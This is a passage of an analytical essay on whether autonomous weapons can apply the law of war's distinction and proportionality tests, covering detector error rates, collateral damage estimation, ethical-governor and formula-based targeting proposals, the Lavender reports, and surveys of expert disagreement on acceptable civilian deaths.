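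The program can also mistake a civilian for a combatant. Under the 2009 guidance, people who use force to defend themselves against unlawful violence are not taking part in hostilities. But a shopkeeper who aims a rifle at soldiers looting his shop would meet both of the program's conditions. Wood thinks targeting on this basis is unlikely to hit protected people. That depends on where the army sends the weapon, and he himself notes that civilians in failed states and civil wars often have to carry arms.

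Wood points out that an attacker may at any time target members of an organised armed group who have a continuous combat function, even when they are doing nothing hostile. If two people are asleep in the same farmhouse, whether an attacker may target each of them then depends on that person's role in the group.

### Surrender and wounds

A uniformed soldier can also stop being a lawful target. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they don't fight on or try to escape. Such people are called *hors de combat*, or "out of the fight". The article protects those who "should be recognized" as such. This is an objective test, so it is no defence for an attacker to say that he noticed nothing.

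Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine would have to understand a soldier's intentions to know that he was surrendering. Wood replies that the treaty requires the soldier to express his intention clearly, and that his enemies have no duty to guess at intentions he has not expressed. The usual signals, such as laying down a weapon and raising both hands, are patterns that a machine can learn. He cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns can already recognise several of them.

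He is right that nobody has to look into the soldier's mind, but people still have to know what a signal means. The ICRC points out that the law recognises no single way of surrendering. Some states, including Belgium, Cameroon and France, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while others, including Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States, treat it as a request to talk. Even a perfect flag detector would not resolve that disagreement. The ICRC also worries about movements that look alike. A soldier bending to put down his rifle before raising his hands may produce much the same sensor data as one about to lift a rifle to his shoulder.

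Whether a wound protects someone from attack is more a question of fact, since it depends on whether the person can still defend himself. But the answer may change within seconds, and the signs vary widely. The ICRC mentions soldiers lying unconscious, gesturing incoherently because of pain, or moving towards the enemy's lines to get medical help. Wood replies that even a severe wound doesn't protect someone who keeps fighting, and that the law expects less of an attacker who could not have seen the wound.

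The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Armies must not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC warns that swarms of weapons unable to recognise the helpless might break this rule by repeatedly striking the same soldiers. Wood accepts that an autonomous weapon needs at least a minimal means of recognising the helpless, unless its users limit it so that it cannot kill the survivors of its first strike.

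### How sure is sure enough?

All these judgements must rely on incomplete information. Article 50(1) of the Protocol provides for this with a presumption that a person is a civilian "in case of doubt". A detector's error rate is only a partial measure of that doubt.

In an invented example, 1,000 people live in a district and 50 of them are fighters. A detector flags 95 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. On average, it will flag 47.5 of the 50 fighters and 47.5 of the 950 civilians, so half of the people it flags will be civilians. Its manufacturer could still truthfully say that it is right about 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians.

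The result depends on how common fighters are. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same detector would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, so 95 per cent of those flagged would be fighters. A manufacturer therefore cannot certify a detector as reliable enough without knowing where an army will use it. This supports Wood's complaint in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that critics of these weapons treat reliability as a simple measure.

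To decide whether to attack someone the detector has flagged, a commander also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the person is a fighter, W the cost of wrongly attacking a civilian, and M the cost of missing a fighter. If the commander attacks, the expected cost is (1 − p)W, because there is a probability of 1 − p that the victim is a civilian. If the commander holds fire, the expected cost is pM. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

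(1 − p)W < pM

Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), and so

p > W/(W + M)

The threshold is 0.50 if the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.90 if killing a civilian is 9 times as bad as missing a fighter, and 0.99 if killing a civilian is 99 times as bad. In the original district, p is 0.50 for the people the detector flags, so the commander should hold fire under either of the stricter thresholds.

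The false-alarm rate would have to be much lower for p to reach 0.90 or 0.99. If the detector still finds 47.5 fighters, reaching 0.90 means flagging only one civilian for every nine fighters. That is about 5.3 of the 950 civilians, a false-alarm rate of about 0.56 per cent. Reaching 0.99 means flagging only about 0.48 civilians on average, a rate of about 0.05 per cent, which is a hundredth of the original rate.

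A second look can help if it brings new information. Suppose another detector with the same error rates checks everyone the first one flagged, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. It will flag about 45 of the fighters and only 2.4 of the civilians, which raises p to 0.95. But if both detectors mistake a broom for a rifle, the second will repeat the first one's errors and p will hardly change.

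The sensor and information about the district supply p, but the threshold has to come from how much doubt the law tolerates, and the Protocol doesn't give a figure. Read literally, "in case of doubt" would rule out attacking anyone whose status was less than certain. The ICRC instead asks whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack" in the circumstances. Deciding what is sufficient takes a value judgment, so the decision to act on an uncertain answer isn't purely factual, even where the person's status is.

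The formula also lowers the threshold as the military stakes rise, which many lawyers would resist. Missing a fighter who is about to fire on a crowded hospital is much worse than missing one who is asleep. If M rises from a ninth of W to equal W, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.50, so the commander could attack someone as likely as not to be a civilian. The presumption would then protect civilians least when an attacker most wanted to fire. A court could avoid this by requiring a minimum value of p whatever the military stakes, but it would have to choose that minimum.

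### The 200-metre margin

The judges who tried Ante Gotovina also had to infer what the Croatian army was aiming at when it shelled Knin and other towns in August 1995. They set a limit of 200 metres on how far a shell could land from a military target and still be presumed to have been aimed at it. The appeal judges rejected that limit in 2012 because the trial court had no evidence to support the figure, and they acquitted him.

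What a gunner aimed at is a fact, though outsiders can rarely observe it. The distance between the crater and the nearest lawful target is a proxy for it, and its value as evidence depends on how widely the guns scatter their shells. Suppose that every shell was aimed at a lawful target and that the shots fell around it in a bell-shaped pattern, equally spread in all directions. If half of them landed within 95 metres of the target, between 4 and 5 per cent would still land more than 200 metres away. If the guns were more accurate and half landed within 60 metres, only about one in 2,200 would land that far away. (These figures are also invented.) Finding 4 or 5 per cent of shells beyond 200 metres could therefore be ordinary scatter from the first set of guns, but strong evidence that the second set was not always aimed at a lawful target.

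### The weapon and its use

In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, Winter (2020) argues that it is unlawful to deploy autonomous weapons built with the technology of the time. He accepts that machines may now be better than humans at observing and recognising things. But he argues that distinction also requires judgement based on an awareness of the situation, and that machines remain much more limited in this. His conclusion would need revisiting if machines' judgement improved.

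Wood thinks this kind of argument is mistaken because the law places the duty of distinction on the people who use a weapon, not on the weapon itself. Rifles and bombs, for example, cannot tell a soldier from a child. Distinction forbids particular uses of a weapon, and the weapon's limitations help to show which ones. On this view, a primitive autonomous weapon might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert but unlawful in a town where it would mistake bulldozers for tanks. The Protocol does ban weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, but Wood denies that autonomous weapons as a class fit that description.

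Wood tests his view on a deliberately hard case. An enemy command centre in a city contains military staff and between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker has a guided bomb that would kill everyone inside and a small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone is expected to kill the soldiers and between three and five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood assumes that the military gain would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. He concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and would normally have to choose it over the bomb because it causes less harm.

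An obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner because she is near the target, whereas the drone selects and shoots her. Wood answers that the drone selects nobody in the legal sense. It carries out a process, as a guided missile does. Only the commander acts, and he has directed the drone at a military command centre. If he does not attack civilians by dropping the bomb, he does not attack them by sending the drone either.

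That answer depends on what counts as one attack. Wood treats the use of the drone against the building as one attack. The ICRC argues that there is a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, and that this attack begins when a human activates the weapon. If so, the shot at the cleaner is a separate attack and must itself comply with the rules. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on what an attack is, and the Protocol's definition, "acts of violence against the adversary", doesn't resolve the disagreement.

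Wood's argument shows that Winter's conclusion is too broad. A gun that shoots down missiles over empty sea needs no judgement about civilians after someone has switched it on. But the command-centre example works largely because a human has already judged that the building is a military objective, and because the drone stays inside it. If the commander sent the same drone to search the whole district for fighters, nobody would have made a judgement about most of the people it encountered. Wood himself warns that an autonomous weapon without limits of time and place could pose grave risks over a large area.

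### Keeping to objects that stay military

The ICRC would make such limits a rule. In August 2026, as states discussed a possible treaty in Geneva, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts of the states' text contained this restriction, and the ICRC wants it restored.

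The reason is the delay between human judgement and the strike. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether everything that might trigger it will be a lawful target when it does. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. The person could have been right about the bus when they activated the weapon and still have caused an attack on civilians. A tank is much less likely to change status in that time and is easier to tell from civilian vehicles. The proposal therefore limits autonomous weapons to the cases where Schuller's description of distinction is most accurate.

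Even there it is not completely accurate. A tank's crew may climb out with their hands up, or abandon it, so destroying it no longer offers any advantage. Wood mentions that anti-radiation missiles may home in on civilian radars. The ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower than with other targets. Like most rules, this one would forbid some harmless uses, such as sending an autonomous weapon against requisitioned trucks on a desert road with no civilians for miles.

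The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded or surrendering soldiers. That ban would rule out the drone in Wood's example and leave the commander with the bomb, which kills more civilians. But the ICRC also objects to these weapons because it expects that, once they exist, police forces may use them and armed groups may acquire them. Neither would be limited to attacking a building that a commander had already identified as a military headquarters.

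## Can the proportionality of an attack be calculated?

Even if armies used autonomous weapons only against tanks, radars and warships, as the ICRC proposes, some of those targets would be near homes. To judge whether a strike is proportionate, someone has to forecast the civilian harm and the military advantage, then decide whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Armed forces have a detailed method for forecasting the harm, but no equivalent for forecasting the advantage or comparing the two.

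### Estimating the harm

Collateral damage estimation is the military term for forecasting civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American method, which centres on five questions. Have the attackers positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects? Could another weapon, or another way of using the same one, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties are likely? Finally, would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

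Analysts use the method's tables to help answer the questions about hazards, weapons and casualties, in up to five levels of analysis. At level 1, they draw a boundary around the target large enough to contain the effects of almost any non-nuclear US weapon. If they find nothing civilian inside it, they rate the risk "low" and stop.

If the analysts do find something, they look for ways to shrink the boundary. At level 2 they consider precision-guided weapons in general, and at level 3 they examine particular weapons. At level 4 they add restrictions such as a delayed fuse, which lets a bomb bury itself before it explodes, so that the ground absorbs the fragments. Each restriction can make the mission less likely to succeed or put the attacking forces in more danger. If civilian buildings are still too close, the analysts move to level 5 and estimate casualties.

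In outline, analysts estimate casualties by multiplying the floor area that the weapon would affect by the number of people they expect per unit of area at that time of day, and then by the share of those people whom the weapon is likely to kill or injure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bomb would affect 1,200 square metres of the apartment block beside the radar, that two people sleep in every 100 square metres, and that a quarter of them would become casualties. That makes 24 people and six casualties, which gives the commander's estimate of six deaths if all six die. But if families fleeing another district have doubled the number of residents, the estimate should be 12, and the multiplication would not reveal the error.

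People have also made value judgements inside the method, including how much risk counts as "low". Up to level 3, a "low" rating means that someone standing unprotected in the open, in a summer uniform, would have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound.

Analysts have some discretion too. They usually base their casualty estimate on the nearest civilian building, but they may use the weakest one nearby instead, which can raise the estimate. The Joint Chiefs require them to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed. Two analysts could therefore give different figures for the same strike without either making a mistake.

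### What the estimate leaves out

In the American estimate, analysts assume that weapons work as designed. They exclude pedestrians, passing cars and anyone else whose presence they cannot reasonably predict. They also exclude secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off ammunition or fuel, because they cannot predict these consistently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to keep that extra risk in mind, but the estimate still omits part of the harm that Article 51(5)(b) covers.

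According to a footnote in the same document, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target. The casualty estimate cannot correct for that, because analysts take the identification as given. If the object beside the apartment block is really a satellite dish, an estimate of six deaths may be accurate, but the strike would bring no military advantage.

The later effects of an attack are even harder to calculate. American specialists model some of them, such as toxic plumes and floods from a broken dam. But a count of the people near an explosion omits a patient who dies when a damaged line cuts power to a hospital, or a child who falls ill after a pumping station stops. To include them, analysts would have to predict how long repairs would take, whether the hospital had fuel for its generator, and where people would go for water. These are questions of fact, but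 often nobody can answer them before the strike.

Forecasts improve when people compare them with what happened, but the American armed forces apparently seldom made that comparison. Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian harm, told the trade publication Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differed, and that the Pentagon needed statistics on how well its estimation tools worked. He rejected the claim that collecting such statistics was impractical.

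Better forecasts could save many civilian lives. Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, imagines a commander choosing between two plans that would achieve the same objective. The evidence suggests that plan A will kill ten civilians and plan B a hundred. The commander thinks the objective is worth ten lives but not a hundred, so he chooses plan A. The estimates turn out to be reversed, and plan A kills a hundred people. He may have acted reasonably on what he knew, but better evidence would have saved 90 people. Chapa concludes that armed forces have a moral duty to improve their commanders' predictions and to train commanders to recognise when AI-enabled systems are likely to fail.

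Collateral damage estimation is still useful, because without it planners might not notice that a smaller bomb would spare an apartment block. The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its method as "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework". The American course on the subject still includes a casualty estimation worksheet, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026).

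### What is the radar worth?

Attackers also have to predict the military advantage, which may be harder than predicting the harm. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a camp near Khost in Afghanistan, where it expected to find Osama bin Laden. As Chapa recounts, the missiles hit their target, but bin Laden was in Kandahar, so the attack did not produce the expected advantage.

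Even after the event, people may not agree on what to count. Destroying the radar might save aircraft, shorten the campaign by a day, or discourage the enemy, and these gains are measured in different units. Some may not be military. Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether to count political gains. He cites a 2005 decision in which an arbitration commission accepted an Ethiopian attack on an Eritrean power station. On his reading, the commission accepted it partly because the attack was meant to press Eritrea to agree to a ceasefire.

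In this 2018 article, Winter was more hopeful about proportionality than he was about distinction two years later, when he argued that autonomous weapons could not comply with it. He takes up a suggestion by the scholars Michael Newton and Larry May that attackers should, where feasible, express the military advantage as lives saved. Both sides of the comparison would then be in the same unit.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the commander plans to send 40 two-person aircraft past the radar, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being shot down. He can expect to lose two aircraft and their four aircrew, so he can expect to save four lives by destroying the radar. But if he could send the aircraft by a longer, safe route, the strike would save only fuel and time. If the enemy has a second radar nearby, destroying the first may achieve very little. The number of lives saved therefore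 depends on what both sides would otherwise have done.

The result also depends on the period the attacker chooses. Winter accepts the view of the United Kingdom and other states that military advantage should be judged for the attack as a whole, but only if the attacker also counts the harm over the whole operation, including long-term effects on civilians' physical and mental health. Otherwise the attacker would compare the gains from the whole operation with the casualties from only part of it.

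### Arkin's ethical governor

In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a way to build the entire test into a weapon. His "ethical governor" is software between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks none of the governor's programmed prohibitions and at least one of the robot's orders requires it.

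If the attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target while causing as little civilian harm as possible. The limit on that harm rises with the target's military necessity. If no combination stays within the limit, the robot holds fire.

In one simulation by Arkin and his colleagues, an unmanned aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the site was protected. This case is relatively easy for software because a ban on attacking cemeteries involves no weighing. To judge proportionality, the software needs a scale of military necessity and a limit on harm for each point on that scale, and people have to supply both. If they set the limits too high, the governor will reliably permit excessive attacks.

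### A targeting system in formulas

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a 2022 proposal by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, shows more precisely where those human choices enter. It follows the cycle that American and NATO commanders use to plan attacks, in which they define their goals, analyse targets, compare weapons, assign a weapon to a target, carry out the attack and assess the results. The paper works out which legal test belongs at which stage and turns several of these tests into formulas.

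Their hypothetical system begins with intelligence about the situation and the commander's goals. It lists the possible attacks and predicts the results of each, with probabilities. It then scores every result for military advantage and incidental harm. Human annotators would score a set of possible results, and a machine-learning program would use those scores to learn how to score new ones. Finally, the system averages the scores for each attack, giving more weight to more likely results.

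The legal tests use these averages. One module removes attacks that would break a treaty, and another removes those that would not achieve the commander's goals. For proportionality, the system divides incidental harm (IH) by military advantage (MA) and treats the attack as legal only if

IH/MA ≤ p

where p is the highest ratio that is not excessive. Two further filters cover the duty to minimise harm and the duty to choose the least harmful of several targets that offer a similar advantage. The system ranks any attacks that pass every test by their military advantage.

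With this design, a lawyer could read the legal tests and see which one an attack had failed, even though nobody may be able to explain how a neural network produced its scores. A lawyer could also find mistakes in the tests. For example, the filter for minimising harm selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose one plan would kill one civilian for an advantage of 1, and another would kill six for an advantage of 10. The ratios are 1 and 0.6, so the filter selects the plan that kills six, even if the smaller plan would achieve everything the commander wanted. Kwik and colleagues use a ratio because the law lets commanders reject a precaution that would reduce military advantage too much, but that does not justify accepting five more deaths for an advantage the commander does not need.

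The proportionality formula has a more basic gap, because Kwik and colleagues give no value for p. They acknowledge that human commanders do not represent harm or advantage as a number. They do not claim that anyone could build the whole system in practice, and they expect some parts, such as telling combatants from civilians, to remain very difficult.

A follow-up, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), adds a formal model and an experimental verification. Experiments can show whether a program applies its formulas correctly, but not which value of p the law requires. A later version of the proposal, *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), leaves it to military judgement whether to delegate these tasks.

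### The missing exchange rate

The gap is easier to see if the test is written without a fraction. Let H be the expected harm, A the anticipated advantage, and k the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Harm is excessive when

H > kA

Here k does the same job as p. Suppose the strike on the radar has an expected harm of six deaths and an advantage of 3 units. If k is 1, the strike can justify three deaths, so six are excessive and the formula forbids it. If k is 3, it can justify nine, and the formula permits it. The facts about the radar and the apartment block are the same in both cases. (These numbers are an illustration. No army or court has adopted them.)

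The law specifies neither a value for k nor a unit for A. If the analysts scored advantage on a scale with ten times as many points, the radar would be worth 30 units instead of 3, and the strike would be lawful even with k at 1. To solve the problem, a legislature would therefore have to define a unit of military advantage as well as set a value for k.

The formula also assumes that the permitted harm rises in proportion to the advantage. With k at 3, an advantage of 300 units would justify 900 civilian deaths. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol rejects this because it holds that incidental losses should never be extensive. Many military lawyers disagree with the commentary, since the treaty forbids "excessive" harm and does not mention "extensive" harm. A programmer would have to take a side when deciding whether to add an upper limit to the formula.

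### Six deaths or a 10 per cent chance of sixty

Suppose the commander can attack the radar in two ways. One would certainly kill six residents. The other has a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 10 per cent chance of bringing down the whole block and killing sixty. Both attacks have a mean of six deaths, and the formula permits both when k and A are each 3.

The treaty refers to harm that "may be expected", but does not define "expected" as the statistical mean. The risky attack would count as harmless if the word meant the most likely outcome, but as causing sixty deaths, far over the limit of nine, if it meant the worst plausible outcome.

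There is a case for using the mean, since a hundred independent attacks of either kind would kill 600 people on average. But the certain attacks would kill exactly 600, while the total for the risky ones could easily be 180 higher or lower. A collapse that kills sixty neighbours may also destroy a community in a way that ten separate attacks killing six people each would not, and a commander might reasonably take that into account. Another might refuse to choose an attack that was certain to kill civilians when he could choose one that would probably kill nobody.

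Software could represent the concern about disasters by, for example, counting the first ten deaths in an attack once and any further deaths twice. Sixty deaths would then count as 110, and a 10 per cent chance of them would count as 11, which is over the limit of nine. Six certain deaths would still count as six. The system that Kwik and colleagues describe could learn something like this if its annotators scored sixty deaths as more than ten times as bad as six. The annotators would then be setting how the system treats risk, perhaps without knowing it.

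### Casualty cut-offs

For years, the American armed forces used a much simpler number, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this number, the commander had to ask someone more senior for approval. The cut-off was reportedly 30 for some strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It determined in advance who would decide on a strike, but not whether the strike was lawful. A strike below the cut-off could still be disproportionate, and a senior officer could approve one above it.

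The Pentagon removed these values from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that such a number was a "forcing mechanism". Without one, she argued, nothing obliged commanders to discuss, before entering a theatre of war, what level of civilian casualties was acceptable. That is a good reason to have a number, but officers may come to treat it as an allowance. An officer who may accept up to five civilian deaths has less reason to ask whether a particular target justifies four.

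*+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported in April 2024 that something similar had happened in Gaza. Its reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas fighter that an AI system called Lavender had marked. The officers said the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders.

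The report also says that if the army believed half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, its software would count a house that normally held ten people as holding five. As with Robodebt's averaged incomes, a correct average could still give a badly wrong figure for a particular house.

The army denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants, and that its information systems were only tools for analysts. It also said its procedures required an individual assessment of the advantage and expected harm for each target, and that it did not strike when the harm would be excessive.

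The two accounts differ on who made the judgement. If the officers' account is right, the army fixed kA at 15 or 20 for a whole category of people. Like a flat limit of five deaths for every target, that number could not replace the weighing that the treaty requires for each attack. If the army's account is right, officers still weighed each strike separately, and any general limit was at most a starting point.

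### Values without a common unit

One philosophical objection is that k has no correct value. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. To apply his test for this, suppose a commander cannot say whether destroying the radar is worth six lives. If the two were exactly equal in value, reducing the deaths to five would settle the matter. But a commander who was unsure about six deaths may well be unsure about five, which suggests that the two were never equal.

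The formula cannot represent this, because any fixed k and A set an exact point of balance at which one more death always makes the harm excessive.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, agrees that many values lack a common unit but argues that people can still compare them. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A great composer and a great sculptor may be on a par in creativity. Neither is more creative, and a slight improvement in one would not make him more creative than the other, yet both are clearly more creative than a bad painter.

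Chang has applied this to AI, including in her essay *Human in the Loop!* (2024). Developers usually build systems that rank options as better, worse or equal, and they use measurable proxies for values. She thinks both practices are mistaken, and that a system should be able to recognise when two options are on a par and leave the choice to a person, who can commit to one.

The usual reply to the objection is that people often compare things that have no common unit. In 1998 President Clinton's advisers considered bombing a tannery that bin Laden owned. Clinton took it off the list because, according to the official inquiry that Chapa quotes, he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without seriously hurting bin Laden. He could decide this without a unit for measuring military advantage. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, whom Winter cites, expects broad agreement about attacks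 at either extreme and difficulty with those towards the middle.

This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that proportionality is meaningless. It also suggests a more modest use for a machine, in which designers replace the single value of k with a range, say from 1 to 4. With A at 3, the system would accept up to three deaths, reject more than 12, and refer anything in between to a person, including the radar strike with its six deaths. But the people who choose the ends of the range would have to agree on the clear cases. Experiments can test whether experts agree even that far.

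Somebody also has to decide what the machine does when it cannot reach a person, which Winter points out may happen because there is too little time or the enemy is jamming the signal. The machine could hold fire. But the treaty forbids only excessive harm, and the natural reading is that harm is not excessive if the deaths and the advantage are on a par. On that reading, the law lets the attacker go ahead in the hardest cases, so a machine that held fire would follow a stricter rule than the law.

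### Is the test utilitarian?

Winter thinks the comparison is less mysterious, because proportionality "simply is a utilitarian principle". Utilitarians judge an action by the good and bad it produces. Jeremy Bentham, who developed the theory in the eighteenth century, proposed adding up the pleasures and pains of everyone affected, taking into account features such as their intensity, duration and certainty. Winter would replace pleasure with military gain and pain with harm, and count an attack as proportionate if the gain is greater.

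He would have policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and officers set the values before the war, when they were calm and in no danger, and the weapon would then apply them. He does not think a machine could set the values itself. He observes that governments already put numbers on life. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $9.6 million for each death that a safety measure would prevent.

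That comparison is weaker than it looks, because drivers who pay for safer roads also benefit from them, whereas the residents of the apartment block would die for their enemy's advantage. The Protocol also differs from Bentham's theory in which harms it counts. A utilitarian would include the deaths of the radar's crew, since soldiers feel pain as much as civilians do, but Article 51(5)(b) counts only harm to civilians and civilian objects. A utilitarian would also consider whether the attacker's victory would make the world better, but the Protocol treats an aggressor's military advantage the same as a defender's.

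Winter's version also implicitly sets k at 1, because it makes an attack unlawful as soon as harm exceeds gain, with both measured in lives. The strike that would save four aircrew and kill six residents would be unlawful, but it would be lawful if it saved seven. That is a possible rule, but the states that drafted the Protocol wrote "excessive", not "greater". Someone could hold that killing six civilians to save seven soldiers is excessive, because soldiers accept risks that civilians do not. An army might hold that killing six civilians to save five of its soldiers is not excessive. People can therefore still disagree about the value of k even when harm and gain are measured in the same unit.

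Winter hopes that states will agree on the weights and publish them, and that public pressure will lead them to give civilian harm more weight than they do now. The German experts who advised on self-driving cars were more cautious. They allowed manufacturers to program cars to reduce the number of people injured, but declined to set general rules for choosing one life over another. Publishing the weights would also help an enemy protect its targets. If it knew that an autonomous weapon was programmed to attack a radar only if it expected no more than nine civilian deaths, it could deter an attack by keeping enough civilians beside the radar to exceed that limit.

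## How far do people agree when they apply these standards?

Winter hopes that states will agree on weights for harm and advantage, which is more realistic if experienced people already use similar weights. Schuller's required level of performance also depends on agreement, because "human performance" is not a single level if competent officers give very different answers about the same strike. Engineers would have a stable level to match if those officers mostly agreed, even though the standard is evaluative.

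The committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor in 2000 expected only partial agreement. Its report gives two easy cases. An army may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. In harder cases, the committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to weigh military advantage against civilian injury in the same way. Even commanders might disagree in close cases if they differed in doctrine, combat experience or national military history.

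The committee expected its "reasonable military commander" to settle these values, and thought such commanders would often agree that harm was clearly disproportionate. But if the lawyer and the commander weigh lives differently, choosing the commander as the standard settles their disagreement in favor of the commander's values.

### Two targets and 1,483 people

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how far experts agree about proportionality. Three of the researchers describe the experiment in more detail in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019). The team recruited 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. About 70 per cent of the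 academics considered themselves qualified to join an official inquiry into an attack.

Everyone read about a war in which country B had invaded country A without justification. In one scenario, A could attack the headquarters of B's general staff, which would seriously damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A could attack a relatively small air base, one of three that B was using. Both targets were near a densely populated area. No other attack would bring the same advantage with less harm, and the opportunity would probably be gone the next day.

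The researchers first asked whether each target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. About 91 per cent of the academics and 97 per cent of the officers accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target, but only 74 per cent of the public did. Those who accepted a target then chose one of four answers: the attack was permissible only if it put no civilians at risk, it was permissible even if it killed almost any number of civilians, it was permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to fill in, or they could not give a reasoned answer.

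The academics and officers mostly avoided the two extremes, which suggests that they understood the principle. The public's answers were spread fairly evenly over both extremes and the numerical option. The people who did give a number gave these ceilings:

| Group | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Air base: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 deaths (50 to 500) | 50 deaths (15 to 100) |
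| Officers | 50 deaths (30 to 200) | 50 deaths (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 deaths (10 to 100) | 40 deaths (12 to 100) |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. The middle half leaves out the lowest and highest quarters, so even without the more extreme answers, the officers' ceilings for the headquarters ranged from 30 to 200.

Profession explained little of this variation. Philosophers and lawyers gave similar answers, and so did officers with and without combat experience, although the committee in 2000 had thought combat experience might matter. Nationality mattered much more. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israeli officers. Statman and colleagues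 suggest that part of the reason is that people become less sensitive to differences between numbers as the numbers grow.

To allow for this, they divided the span of the middle half by the median and set 1 as a practical limit for acceptable agreement. No national group of academics or officers met it. The best result was 1.15, for the non-American academics on the headquarters, and the worst was 5.43, for the American officers on the same target.

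The experiment probably overstates how much commanders would disagree in practice. They usually have to accept or reject a particular attack, not name the highest number of deaths they would tolerate. Two officers with ceilings of 60 and 150 would both approve an attack expected to kill 20 people and both reject one expected to kill 1,000. The samples behind the table are also small. For the headquarters, 196 members of the public, 99 officers and only 66 of the 289 academics gave a number. The officers came from only two armies.

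### What people call reasonable

Civil courts have a similar problem when they ask whether care or delay was reasonable. Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, studied how ordinary people answer such questions. According to a summary by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, he asked more than 200 people about 13 quantities, such as the number of weeks by which a building project overruns. The amounts they called reasonable fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. Someone who believes that projects overrun by six weeks on average, and that ideally they would finish on time, might therefore call three weeks reasonable. (These figures are invented.)

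In a later essay, *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) concludes that people's intuitive idea of what is reasonable mixes what people do with what they ought to do, rather than adding up costs and benefits or applying a demanding moral test. Engineers who trained a machine only on records of normal behaviour would have difficulty capturing this idea, because the records would show what people do but not what they ought to do. Normal behaviour can also get worse. If commanders judge one another in the same way, a strike might come to seem reasonable partly because armies had grown less careful. However, Tobia's questions were about civilian life, and the pattern may not carry over to war.

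In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) argue that the concept of reasonableness has a shared core, contrary to the common view that it varies across languages, cultures and legal systems. People can share a concept and still give different numbers, as the officers did with proportionality. When Patel and colleagues put Tobia's questions and 12 new ones to 500 people, a few extreme answers to some of the questions distorted the average, so the researchers removed those answers before comparing the results.

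### Facts, inconsistency and values

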